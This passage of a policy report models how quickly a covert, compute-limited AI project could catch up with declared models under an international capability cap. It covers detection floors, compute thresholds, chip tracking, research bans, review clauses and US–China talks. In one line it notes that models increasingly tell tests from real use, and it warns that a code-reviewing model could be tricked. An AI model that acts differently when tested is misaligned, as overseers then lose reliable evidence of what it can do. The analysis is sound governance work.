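After another t years of growth, the newest declared model takes C × s^t, and the lag becomes

L(t) = (ln(C/F) + t × ln s) / (ln s + ln g).

The hidden project's lag behind the declared models therefore grows by ln s / (ln s + ln g) years each year, or about five months, reaching 13 months after one year and 18 after two. The hidden project still improves, gaining each year what the declared models gained in about seven months.

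The calculation probably understates the lag behind a developer that uses its largest site at full capacity. According to Epoch AI, the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, 150 times the floor. If all of it trained one model for 100 days, a hidden project at the floor would trail that model by about 15 months. The calculation overstates the lag if the declared model used more compute than it needed. If C is GPT-5's compute instead of Grok 4's, the lag is only two months.

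Growth of 5x a year may not last. Chip sales are growing only 2.5x a year, so to keep up that pace the largest runs must take a rising share of new chips, use more efficient number formats or run for longer. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI projects its compute will grow at close to the past rate until about 2028, then more slowly. If s fell to 2.5, the lag would lengthen by between three and four months a year instead of five. If the hidden stock of chips also grew 2.5x a year, the lag wouldn't lengthen.

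### When declared models are frozen

An agreement that caps capability removes the leaders' advantage. Pilz and colleagues describe a similar cap that arises naturally, which they call a performance ceiling. Programs that recognise handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so better methods could barely improve the best programs, but they made good ones available to people with much less computing power. Near a ceiling, efficiency gains improve the leaders' systems less (the performance effect) but still reduce the compute that others need (the access effect), so smaller developers catch up.

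A treaty that caps declared models has the same effect, but the hidden project can exceed the cap. The next table compares three kinds of agreement, assuming the 10,000-chip floor, a C of 5 × 10²⁶ and efficiency gains of 10x a year.

| What declared models may do | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use more compute and better methods | Hidden system trails by 8 months | Trails by 13 months | Trails by 18 months |
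| Use better methods but no more compute | Trails by 8 months | Trails by 13 months | Trails by 14 months |
| Stay frozen | Trails by 8 months | About one month of earlier progress short of the declared model | Ahead, with seven times the compute needed for a match |

In the second case, the lag settles at ln(C/F)/ln g, or 14 months, which is also how long a hidden project needs to catch up with a frozen model. In the third case, the hidden project matches the declared model after 14 months and can then pass it, which would leave the party that broke the agreement with the better system.

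Continued progress isn't the safer choice for every party. A rival's lag protects a state that fears falling behind, but it offers much less protection to a state that fears a particular weapon, because a hidden system can become dangerous while still 18 months behind. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders can use their stronger models for defence, for example to find software vulnerabilities before weaker models exploit them. They expect this to fail where attack is much easier than defence. For example, even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker model helped design.

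### Whether the efficiency rate would stay the same

The frozen case also assumes that methods keep improving at 10x a year while the declared models stand still. Whitfill and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. In their model, researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, so progress depends on experimental compute. If A is algorithmic efficiency and E is experimental compute, then

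dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and λ how much extra experiments help. When E grows at a steady rate, A settles into growth at λ/β times that rate. If an agreement halves the growth rate of experimental compute, it eventually halves ln g too. A g of 10 then becomes √10, or about 3.2, and the 14 months to reach a frozen model become about 28.

If experimental compute stops growing, progress slows further each year. For example, if λ is 1 and β is chosen so that 5x growth in compute produces 10x growth in efficiency, holding compute constant from the first day stretches the 14 months to about 3.4 years.

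Gundlach and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They say that if most efficiency gains come from methods that work best in large runs, limits on compute may slow algorithmic progress substantially.

A negotiator shouldn't count on that extra time yet. Whitfill and colleagues tested their theory on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families and found a roughly constant relationship between training compute and time horizon, the length of task a model can complete. This supports one part of the theory but doesn't test whether algorithmic progress slows when experimental compute does. Their main equation also leaves out researchers' labour, so it assumes that AI systems can't speed up research on a fixed stock of chips. And a cap on declared models wouldn't necessarily limit experiments, because a developer could keep testing methods on small models and a state outside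 the agreement could keep publishing such methods.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models the opposite case, in which progress accelerates. It assumes that installed computing capacity doubles every six months and that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress at a given level of capability. If a constant share of compute goes to research, that pace doubles every year. More capable models also speed up research, and one that outperforms top human experts makes it ten times as fast as one that automates coding does. In the paper's full-speed scenario, the first half of the rise in capability takes about 15 months and the second half takes about three.

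The two models differ because Whitfill and colleagues assume that new ideas get harder to find, which offsets the growth in compute and keeps the rate steady. *Agreements Have a Clock* does not include this effect in its capability equation. If catch-up progress accelerated in the same way, with ln g doubling every year, the 14 months would shrink to ten, and the 2.4 years in the 3x case would shrink to 1.4. These are assumptions about the future, not measurements, so inspectors should treat them as a reason to shorten the interval between revisions.

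### A rough check against open models

Open-weight developers are the nearest public comparison to a project with limited compute. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. This test was generous to open models, which had to win in only 5% of resampled comparisons. When Epoch required the open model to score higher outright, the average lag rose to six months.

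The average gap in scores was 8 points. The frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year, so 8 points is nearly seven months of progress. This agrees better with the stricter test than with the headline figure.

The lag formula gives a similar answer. In his April essay for Epoch AI, Ho writes that Chinese and open-model companies have roughly a tenth of the leaders' compute. With s at 5 and g at 10, a tenfold gap produces a lag of seven months. A threefold saving from distillation would reduce the lag to just under four months. Epoch's figures of four and six months fall between these two results, but this agreement is weak evidence because other plausible values of s, g and d would produce quite different lags.

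Open developers' compute grows along with the leaders', so their lag can stay roughly constant, whereas a hidden project under a fixed detection floor would fall further behind. Open developers can also buy chips, hire staff and query rivals' models more freely than a secret project could. Closed companies sometimes keep their strongest models from the public, and a declared model opened to inspectors might be one of these unreleased models.

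*How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make Epoch's four to six months closer to eight to twelve. Interconnects points out that Epoch and CAISI both test models in simple, standard setups, without the coding tools that developers train them to use. The lag also varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cyber abilities in October 2026, and about seven months on a test of furniture assembly from photographs.

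The comparison is still a reason for inspectors not to rely on the eight months from the formula. The final training run for DeepSeek-V4-Pro would need only about 2,800 H100s for 100 days, well under the 10,000-chip floor. Developers with runs of that size are already within months of the frontier, so a hidden project with equally good methods might be too.

### Signs that a forecast is failing

Inspectors can check each input as new evidence arrives, and some developments should make them revise the date at once:

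- **A model matches the declared one on much less compute than expected.** For Grok 4's level, the central forecast for December 2026 is 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP. A match at 8 × 10²² would put the rate near 50x a year. If nobody reports a match at the forecast level, that is weaker evidence of a slow rate, since few developers attempt one.
- **Open models close the gap without using more compute.** This would suggest that efficient methods are spreading faster than the forecast assumes, or that distillation saves more than threefold.
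- **Declared training records show efficiency gains speeding up.** Inspectors may see this before the public does. It would support a rising rate, especially if AI systems were doing more of the research.
- **Declared training compute grows more slowly than 5x a year.** The lag would then lengthen more slowly, even if inspectors were right about everything else.
- **A weaker model matches the declared one on a restricted ability.** General scores would miss this. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each. An agreement that restricts such abilities needs a separate forecast for them.
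- **Inspectors lose track of more chips, or discover a site they should have found earlier.** Either would mean that the true detection floor is higher than they thought, so the margin is smaller.
- **Each revision brings the date closer.** If the forecast were unbiased, new evidence would push the date back about as often as it pulled it forward. Several revisions in the same direction suggest that the starting figure is too high or the rate too low.

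## Keeping an agreement verifiable as the margin shrinks

When a matching run will soon fit under the detection floor, inspectors and negotiators can delay this in several ways, some for much longer than others. Suppose the run now needs ten times the compute available at the floor, algorithmic efficiency improves 10x a year, and better chips multiply the compute available at the floor by 1.6 each year. The margin then lasts ten months.

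| Response | Months until the run fits under the floor |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Lower the legal threshold | 10 |
| Track every new chip | 12 |
| Find facilities half as large | 13 |
| Restrict research, cutting the rate to 3.2x a year | 17 |
| Restrict research, cutting the rate to 1.26x a year | 39 |
| Track every new chip and cut the rate to 3.2x | 24 |
| Track every new chip and cut the rate to 1.26x | 120 |

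Tracking new chips keeps the compute at the floor from growing, but this extends the time an agreement stays verifiable by only two months while algorithms improve quickly. If research has almost stopped, it adds nearly seven years, because better chips would otherwise cause two-thirds of the remaining loss of margin.

### Lowering the threshold on a schedule

A lower threshold lets inspectors stop smaller training runs in data centres they already monitor, but it doesn't help them find a secret one.

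*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP, monitor training above 10²² FLOP, and let the parties revise both thresholds. Scher and colleagues set these thresholds low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. But they note that some near-frontier models of 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, had used only four or five times the prohibition threshold.

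The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP may already be too high to prohibit a system at Grok 4's level. If efficiency improves 10x a year, the compute needed to match Grok 4 fell below 10²⁴ FLOP around July 2026 and will fall below 10²² FLOP around the middle of 2028. At 3x a year, it will fall below 10²⁴ FLOP in the spring of 2027. Negotiators who revise a threshold therefore have to base it on the compute needed to train a prohibited system just before the next revision.

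Limits on hardware have to fall too. The same proposal allows up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. At 40% of their rated speed, those chips would take five years to do 10²⁴ FLOP. If algorithms became 10 times more efficient in a year, a training run that had needed 10²⁴ FLOP would need only 10²³, which the 16 chips could do in six months. To keep the time at five years, the parties would have to lower the limit to one or two chips. Even if efficiency grew only 3x in a year, they would have to lower it to five. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so a two-chip limit would affect anyone with about $60,000 of hardware, probably including many university groups.

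Inspectors also have more to check. Under Shavit's sampling scheme, lowering the threshold tenfold requires about ten times as many chip inspections, and a search for 100 kW sites could cover up to 30,000 data centres.

Domestic regulators, by contrast, face pressure to raise their thresholds. Ansari notes that the European Union's threshold has stayed at 10²⁵ FLOP while training compute for frontier systems has doubled about every six months. He cites a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶ and review it periodically. The law allows changes but contains no formula for making them. An agreement between rivals might need two thresholds, because the one for identifying the leading declared models has to rise while the one for catching a matching system has to fall.

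### The dispute over compute thresholds

Some researchers doubt that governments should use compute thresholds at all. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker calls current thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small models often outperform larger, older ones, and developers can improve a model in ways that training compute doesn't capture, such as using more compute when it runs. If governments keep using thresholds, she wants them to adjust the thresholds as the field changes and combine compute with other measures of risk.

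Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), though they accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. They recommend it as a first filter because it correlates with capability, regulators can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. A model above the threshold would go through evaluations and risk assessments, which would help decide what its developer has to do. They also want regulators to update the threshold and add other measures as the technology changes.

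Both sides want governments to revise the compute threshold and look at more than compute. They disagree about how many risky models the threshold would miss in the meantime. DeepSeek-V3.2 supports Hooker's criticism of fixed thresholds, because any threshold between its training compute and Grok 4's would have caught Grok 4 and missed DeepSeek-V3.2, which is nearly as capable.

But Hooker's remedies are less useful against a hidden system. Inspectors can't evaluate a model they haven't found, and a threshold that follows the largest new models would rise when it should fall. Heim and Koessler's filter also works only if the developer reports the run or inspectors find it. To help detect a hidden system, the threshold should follow the least compute known to be enough to match the declared model, and evaluations should be reserved for models that inspectors can reach.

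### Tracking chips from the factory

Koopmanschap and Barten expect chip tracking to keep working as training runs shrink, because inspectors record each chip separately on its way from the factory to a monitored data centre. As a last resort, the parties could halt production, since so few plants make the chips.

Smaller runs still make tracking harder because a project needs to divert fewer chips during transport and might eventually manage with simpler chips from a small secret factory. Koopmanschap and Barten think such a factory would still be easier to find than the data centre it supplied. They don't cover consumer graphics chips, which become more important as the compute requirement falls.

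The bigger problem is the chips that manufacturers have already sold. Scher and colleagues argue that inspectors couldn't ignore these chips even if new production soon dwarfed the existing stock, because the danger depends on how many chips go unmonitored, whatever their share of the total. Repeating DeepSeek-V3.2's training run in 100 days would take only about one in every 16,500 of the world's frontier AI chips, far too few to detect from existing ownership records.

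Governments could ask owners to declare their chips, but Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding some. Barnett says a state expecting an agreement might stockpile chips beforehand, and might refuse to let inspectors count the chips in its military data centres. He recommends selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and encouraging them to rent computing power from cloud companies instead, so that most chips stay in a few large sites. Small companies and universities would then depend more on cloud companies.

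Chips that meter their own use would help inspectors check declared data centres, but Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years for enough to enter service. Even if algorithmic efficiency improves by only 3x a year, five and a half years of progress, the shortest wait in that estimate, would reduce a run of 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to about 10²², which one H100 could complete in under ten months. Metering may still help supervise the largest declared runs, but it will probably come too late to reveal a system at Grok 4's level.

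Governments have started cooperating on chip supply, mostly to keep technology away from rivals. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), the United States and nine other countries agreed in November to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. China isn't among them. This cooperation might produce better records of where chips go, but it doesn't show China how many chips the United States has.

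China is also developing its own chips, though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks its chip industry is probably many years behind, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. As Chinese production grows, factory tracking will depend more on access to plants in China and less on the Taiwanese and South Korean companies that now dominate the supply chain.

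### Restricting research into efficiency

Restrictions on research are meant to slow the fall in compute requirements, while threshold revisions and chip tracking respond to it. Scher and colleagues would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) or undermines verification. They would exempt safe, specialised applications such as self-driving cars. Developers could still train medium-sized models below the prohibited threshold, but inspectors would check that they used only approved methods, for example from a published list.

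They give three reasons for restricting research:

- Steady progress makes ever smaller clusters dangerous, until inspectors would have to monitor ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.
- Some advances come suddenly. They cite an estimate that the transformer reduced the compute required by 7.2x, or about two years of progress at the usual rate. A similar discovery could come with little warning.
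- Researchers might find a different approach to AI that needs far less compute than current methods, which would make the whole agreement ineffective.

Barnett thinks governments would need some research restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months. He rates governance failures by how easily governments could reverse them. He thinks they could repair weak monitoring of declared chips and could recover chips that had spread too widely, though with difficulty, but that continued algorithmic progress would be almost impossible to reverse.

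An agreement can't make researchers forget a method. If a tenfold margin disappears in a year, a later ban on research won't restore it, though it can slow any further loss. Inspectors would have to recover the margin by finding smaller facilities. Barnett also sees no reliable way for governments to know when they are about to pass the point of no return, so he recommends acting early. That is difficult because research restrictions would do the most good before most people saw a reason for them.

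### Verifying a research ban

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 mechanisms that governments might use to check compliance. He groups them by target.

| Target | Mechanisms | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence work, interviews, international search warrants | Inspectors usually need a lead |
| Declared laboratories and researchers | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, advance approval of research plans | Undeclared projects escape them |
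| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training code for new methods, monitoring of what people ask models to do | Hidden chips escape them |
| Spread of models and methods | 3 | Protecting algorithms, data and models that can do AI research | Company security probably can't stop a well-resourced state |

Five of the 28 don't verify anything in the usual sense. One of these is having national leaders declare publicly that taking part in a covert project is a serious offence. Others of the 28 need years of development. Scientists haven't established that polygraphs work as screening tools, but Scher includes them because even a weak signal might justify further investigation.

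Reviewing training code may be the most useful way to protect the margin. If a secret team discovered an efficient method on a small cluster and tried it in a large declared data centre, inspectors reviewing the code there could find a method that nobody had published or approved. To avoid inspection, the team would have to use hidden chips for the large run too. That is a serious obstacle when a matching run needs 100,000 chips, but much less of one when it needs about a thousand.

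The early research is very hard to detect. About half the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed no more than eight H100s, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Researchers usually need more compute to confirm that an idea works at full scale, which makes them easier to notice. They may also leave written records, because experiments are hard to manage without notes. Inspectors could use search warrants to find those records, but only once they knew where to look.

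A ban might slow research even without perfect verification. Scher guesses, in an estimate he calls speculative, that criminal penalties and lost investment would cut effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion to effort, a cut to 10% would slow it from 10x a year to 10^0.1, or 1.26x, the lower rate in the first table. If progress depended on the square root of effort, the rate would be about 2.1x. With every new chip tracked, a tenfold margin would then last three years instead of ten.

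The people who stopped would mostly be those who obey the law. A state that had already decided to build a hidden system would worry less about its own courts. But it would still lose the stream of published methods that lets small teams keep up, and would have to run more experiments on its own chips.

### What a research ban would cost

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They hope the restrictions will have negligible effects outside AI but expect them to be fairly broad within it. Researchers might have to register plans before starting work and submit results before publication. Computer scientists often work in public code repositories, so on restricted subjects they would have to change how they work as well as what they study.

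Deciding which research to prohibit is also hard. A method that lets a hospital train a diagnostic model with less compute might help a hidden project as well. Restricting data is even harder, because better data may account for much of the fall in required compute, and developers improve their data for ordinary reasons. Scher suggests limiting the amount of AI-generated training data or the subjects it covers. Inspectors would first need a reliable way to show which data a developer had used, and current methods aren't ready.

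Some checks could do serious harm if misused. A government could use monitoring software on researchers' computers to suppress political opponents or steal commercial secrets. Scher considers whistleblower channels much safer, because they intrude little on anyone's work. He suggests that automated code reviewers could report only possible violations and keep the rest of the code private, but inspectors would have to make sure nobody had tricked the reviewing model.

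Scher and colleagues also accept that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and the American lead. They consider this worthwhile because they think superintelligence might cause human extinction. A negotiator who only wants a capability cap to last two or three years would have a much weaker case for accepting the same losses.

### When AI systems do the research

Research restrictions depend on there being only a small number of people who can advance the field. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are thousands or tens of thousands of them, few enough for inspectors to interview. Developers are trying to automate AI research. If they succeed before an agreement begins, a hidden project will need chips and a suitable model but very few researchers, so inspectors will learn much less from interviews and employment records.

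Automation might help inspectors, because monitoring everything an AI system writes raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring a person. Companies already use classifiers to detect some prohibited uses of their models, and Scher expects adding AI research to the list would be fairly easy. Proving to a rival that the classifiers cover every relevant chip would be much harder. A model small enough for consumer hardware could also run outside this monitoring.

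Governments could try to prevent developers from training such models. Scher's example is a rule that limits computer code to 5% of the training data and sets a maximum score on tests of AI research ability. Such a rule would sacrifice some of the most valuable commercial uses of AI, and it might fail because nobody can reliably establish the upper limit of what a model can do.

For these reasons, inspectors can't assume that a ban would bring the rate down to 1.26x a year. It would be safer to keep using the old rate until several reviews had found evidence from declared laboratories that progress had slowed.

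### Limiting access to models

Restricting access to the declared model's outputs, weights and training methods slows a rival that needs them to catch up, but it doesn't slow the model's owner, who already has them all.

An owner also can't prove that it hasn't kept a secret copy of the weights. Barnett notes that ordinary training creates many copies on different chips, and nobody knows how to verify that a developer has deleted them all. Shared control would therefore have to begin before training, and even then someone might be able to extract the weights from the chips.

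### Evidence from people and from use

Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the best ways to find covert projects. Neither depends directly on the size of the training run. He cites an American programme for reporting financial offences as a model for whistleblower rewards. It pays 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests guaranteeing asylum to whistleblowers and their families, because exposing a state project is more dangerous than exposing a company.

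Inspectors could watch for sudden changes in where researchers work. Barnett thinks a government would struggle to recruit leading researchers into a secret programme without anyone noticing. That argument is weaker if the state reassigns people within an existing laboratory. Intelligence agencies could combine employment records with financial evidence, such as payments for renting chips.

Other agreements include inspection powers that governments don't always use. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member request a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but no member has ever requested one. Negotiators might do better to make some inspections routine, so that requesting one doesn't amount to a public accusation.

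Inspectors might also detect the hidden system through its use. If they have tested every declared model and someone then carries out a cyberattack that none of those models could manage, either the tests underestimated a declared model or someone has an undeclared one. Similarly, if an agreement freezes compute and methods, an unexplained rise in a declared model's test scores suggests that someone has broken the rules. Models can increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use, so Scher treats test scores as a reason to investigate, never as proof.

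A state could avoid leaving such evidence by using its hidden system only for internal work, such as weapons design. Inspectors might then depend entirely on someone inside the project to report it.

### A review clause

An agreement can set a fixed date for its next review, but a fixed date will be too late if efficiency improves unusually fast. A review clause could instead calculate the date from the latest evidence:

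t = ln(M/m) / ln g.

M is the current margin, m is the smallest margin the parties will accept, and g is the highest plausible efficiency rate.

Here is an invented example. When the agreement begins, outside analysts estimate that the least compute known to match the declared model is 10²⁷ FLOP. The detection floor is 10,000 H100s, which can do 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, so the margin is about 29. The parties agree that it must not fall below 3.

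Six months later, a developer matches the model with 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and inspectors confirm the figure from its training records. The margin is now 11.4. The compute requirement has fallen 2.5x in half a year, equivalent to 2.5², or 6.25x, in a full year. But the original outside estimate might have been too low by a factor of two. In that case the requirement has really fallen 5x in six months, or 25x a year. The clause uses the higher rate:

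t = ln(11.4/3) / ln 25 ≈ 0.41 years.

The next review is therefore due in five months. At the measured rate of 6.25x, it would be due in nearly nine. If new chips can still reach hidden facilities, ln 1.6 should also be added to the denominator in the clause, which shortens the interval to a little over four months.

If nobody reports a more efficient match before that review, the measured rate would be zero and the formula would never trigger another review. The clause therefore needs a minimum rate, such as 3x a year, and a maximum interval between reviews, such as six months.

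Either party should be able to call an emergency review after a sudden discovery, without waiting for the scheduled date. Another advance as large as the 7.2x estimated for the transformer would reduce the margin from 11.4 to 1.6 at once.

The clause also has to say what happens if the parties can't agree on a new threshold. Scher and colleagues want to keep decisions quick by limiting how many parties must approve a change, starting with a council of the United States and China. If both had to approve every change, either could keep an outdated threshold in force by refusing. A safer default would automatically lower the threshold by the measured fall in compute needed, unless both parties agreed on another number.

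An automatic reduction still wouldn't improve the detection floor. The parties should decide in advance what to do if the margin reaches 3 and inspectors can't find smaller facilities. They could open more sites to inspection or allow both sides to suspend the capability cap. Negotiating that choice would be much harder after one government had begun to suspect the other.

### US–China talks since September 2026

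Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at summits in September and November 2026. Public reports up to late November give no sign that their governments have taken up verification of training runs or computing power.

In September the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and create a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). VOA reported in mid-November that the channel was not yet working. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent said before the second summit that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Shared tests could eventually help inspectors examine a declared model, but not find a hidden one.

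At the November summit in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. During the same trip, Trump said the United States opposed any global regulation that would control or restrain AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. That position leaves little room for an agreement with binding compute thresholds.

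The incident channel needs some of the same groundwork as verification. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says both governments would first have to make major AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on which incidents to report to each other. Such reports might occasionally reveal an undeclared system in use, but a government would have little reason to report its own.

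Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, argue that companies in both countries don't yet provide the information the channel would need. They note that the main American testing agency has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. They expect binding, verifiable agreements to take a long time.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) draws on earlier cooperation to examine what the two countries could and couldn't verify together. Barnett suggests that governments start by exchanging the locations of their major data centres and information about their models' capabilities. Inspectors could use the list of locations as a baseline when searching later for undeclared sites.
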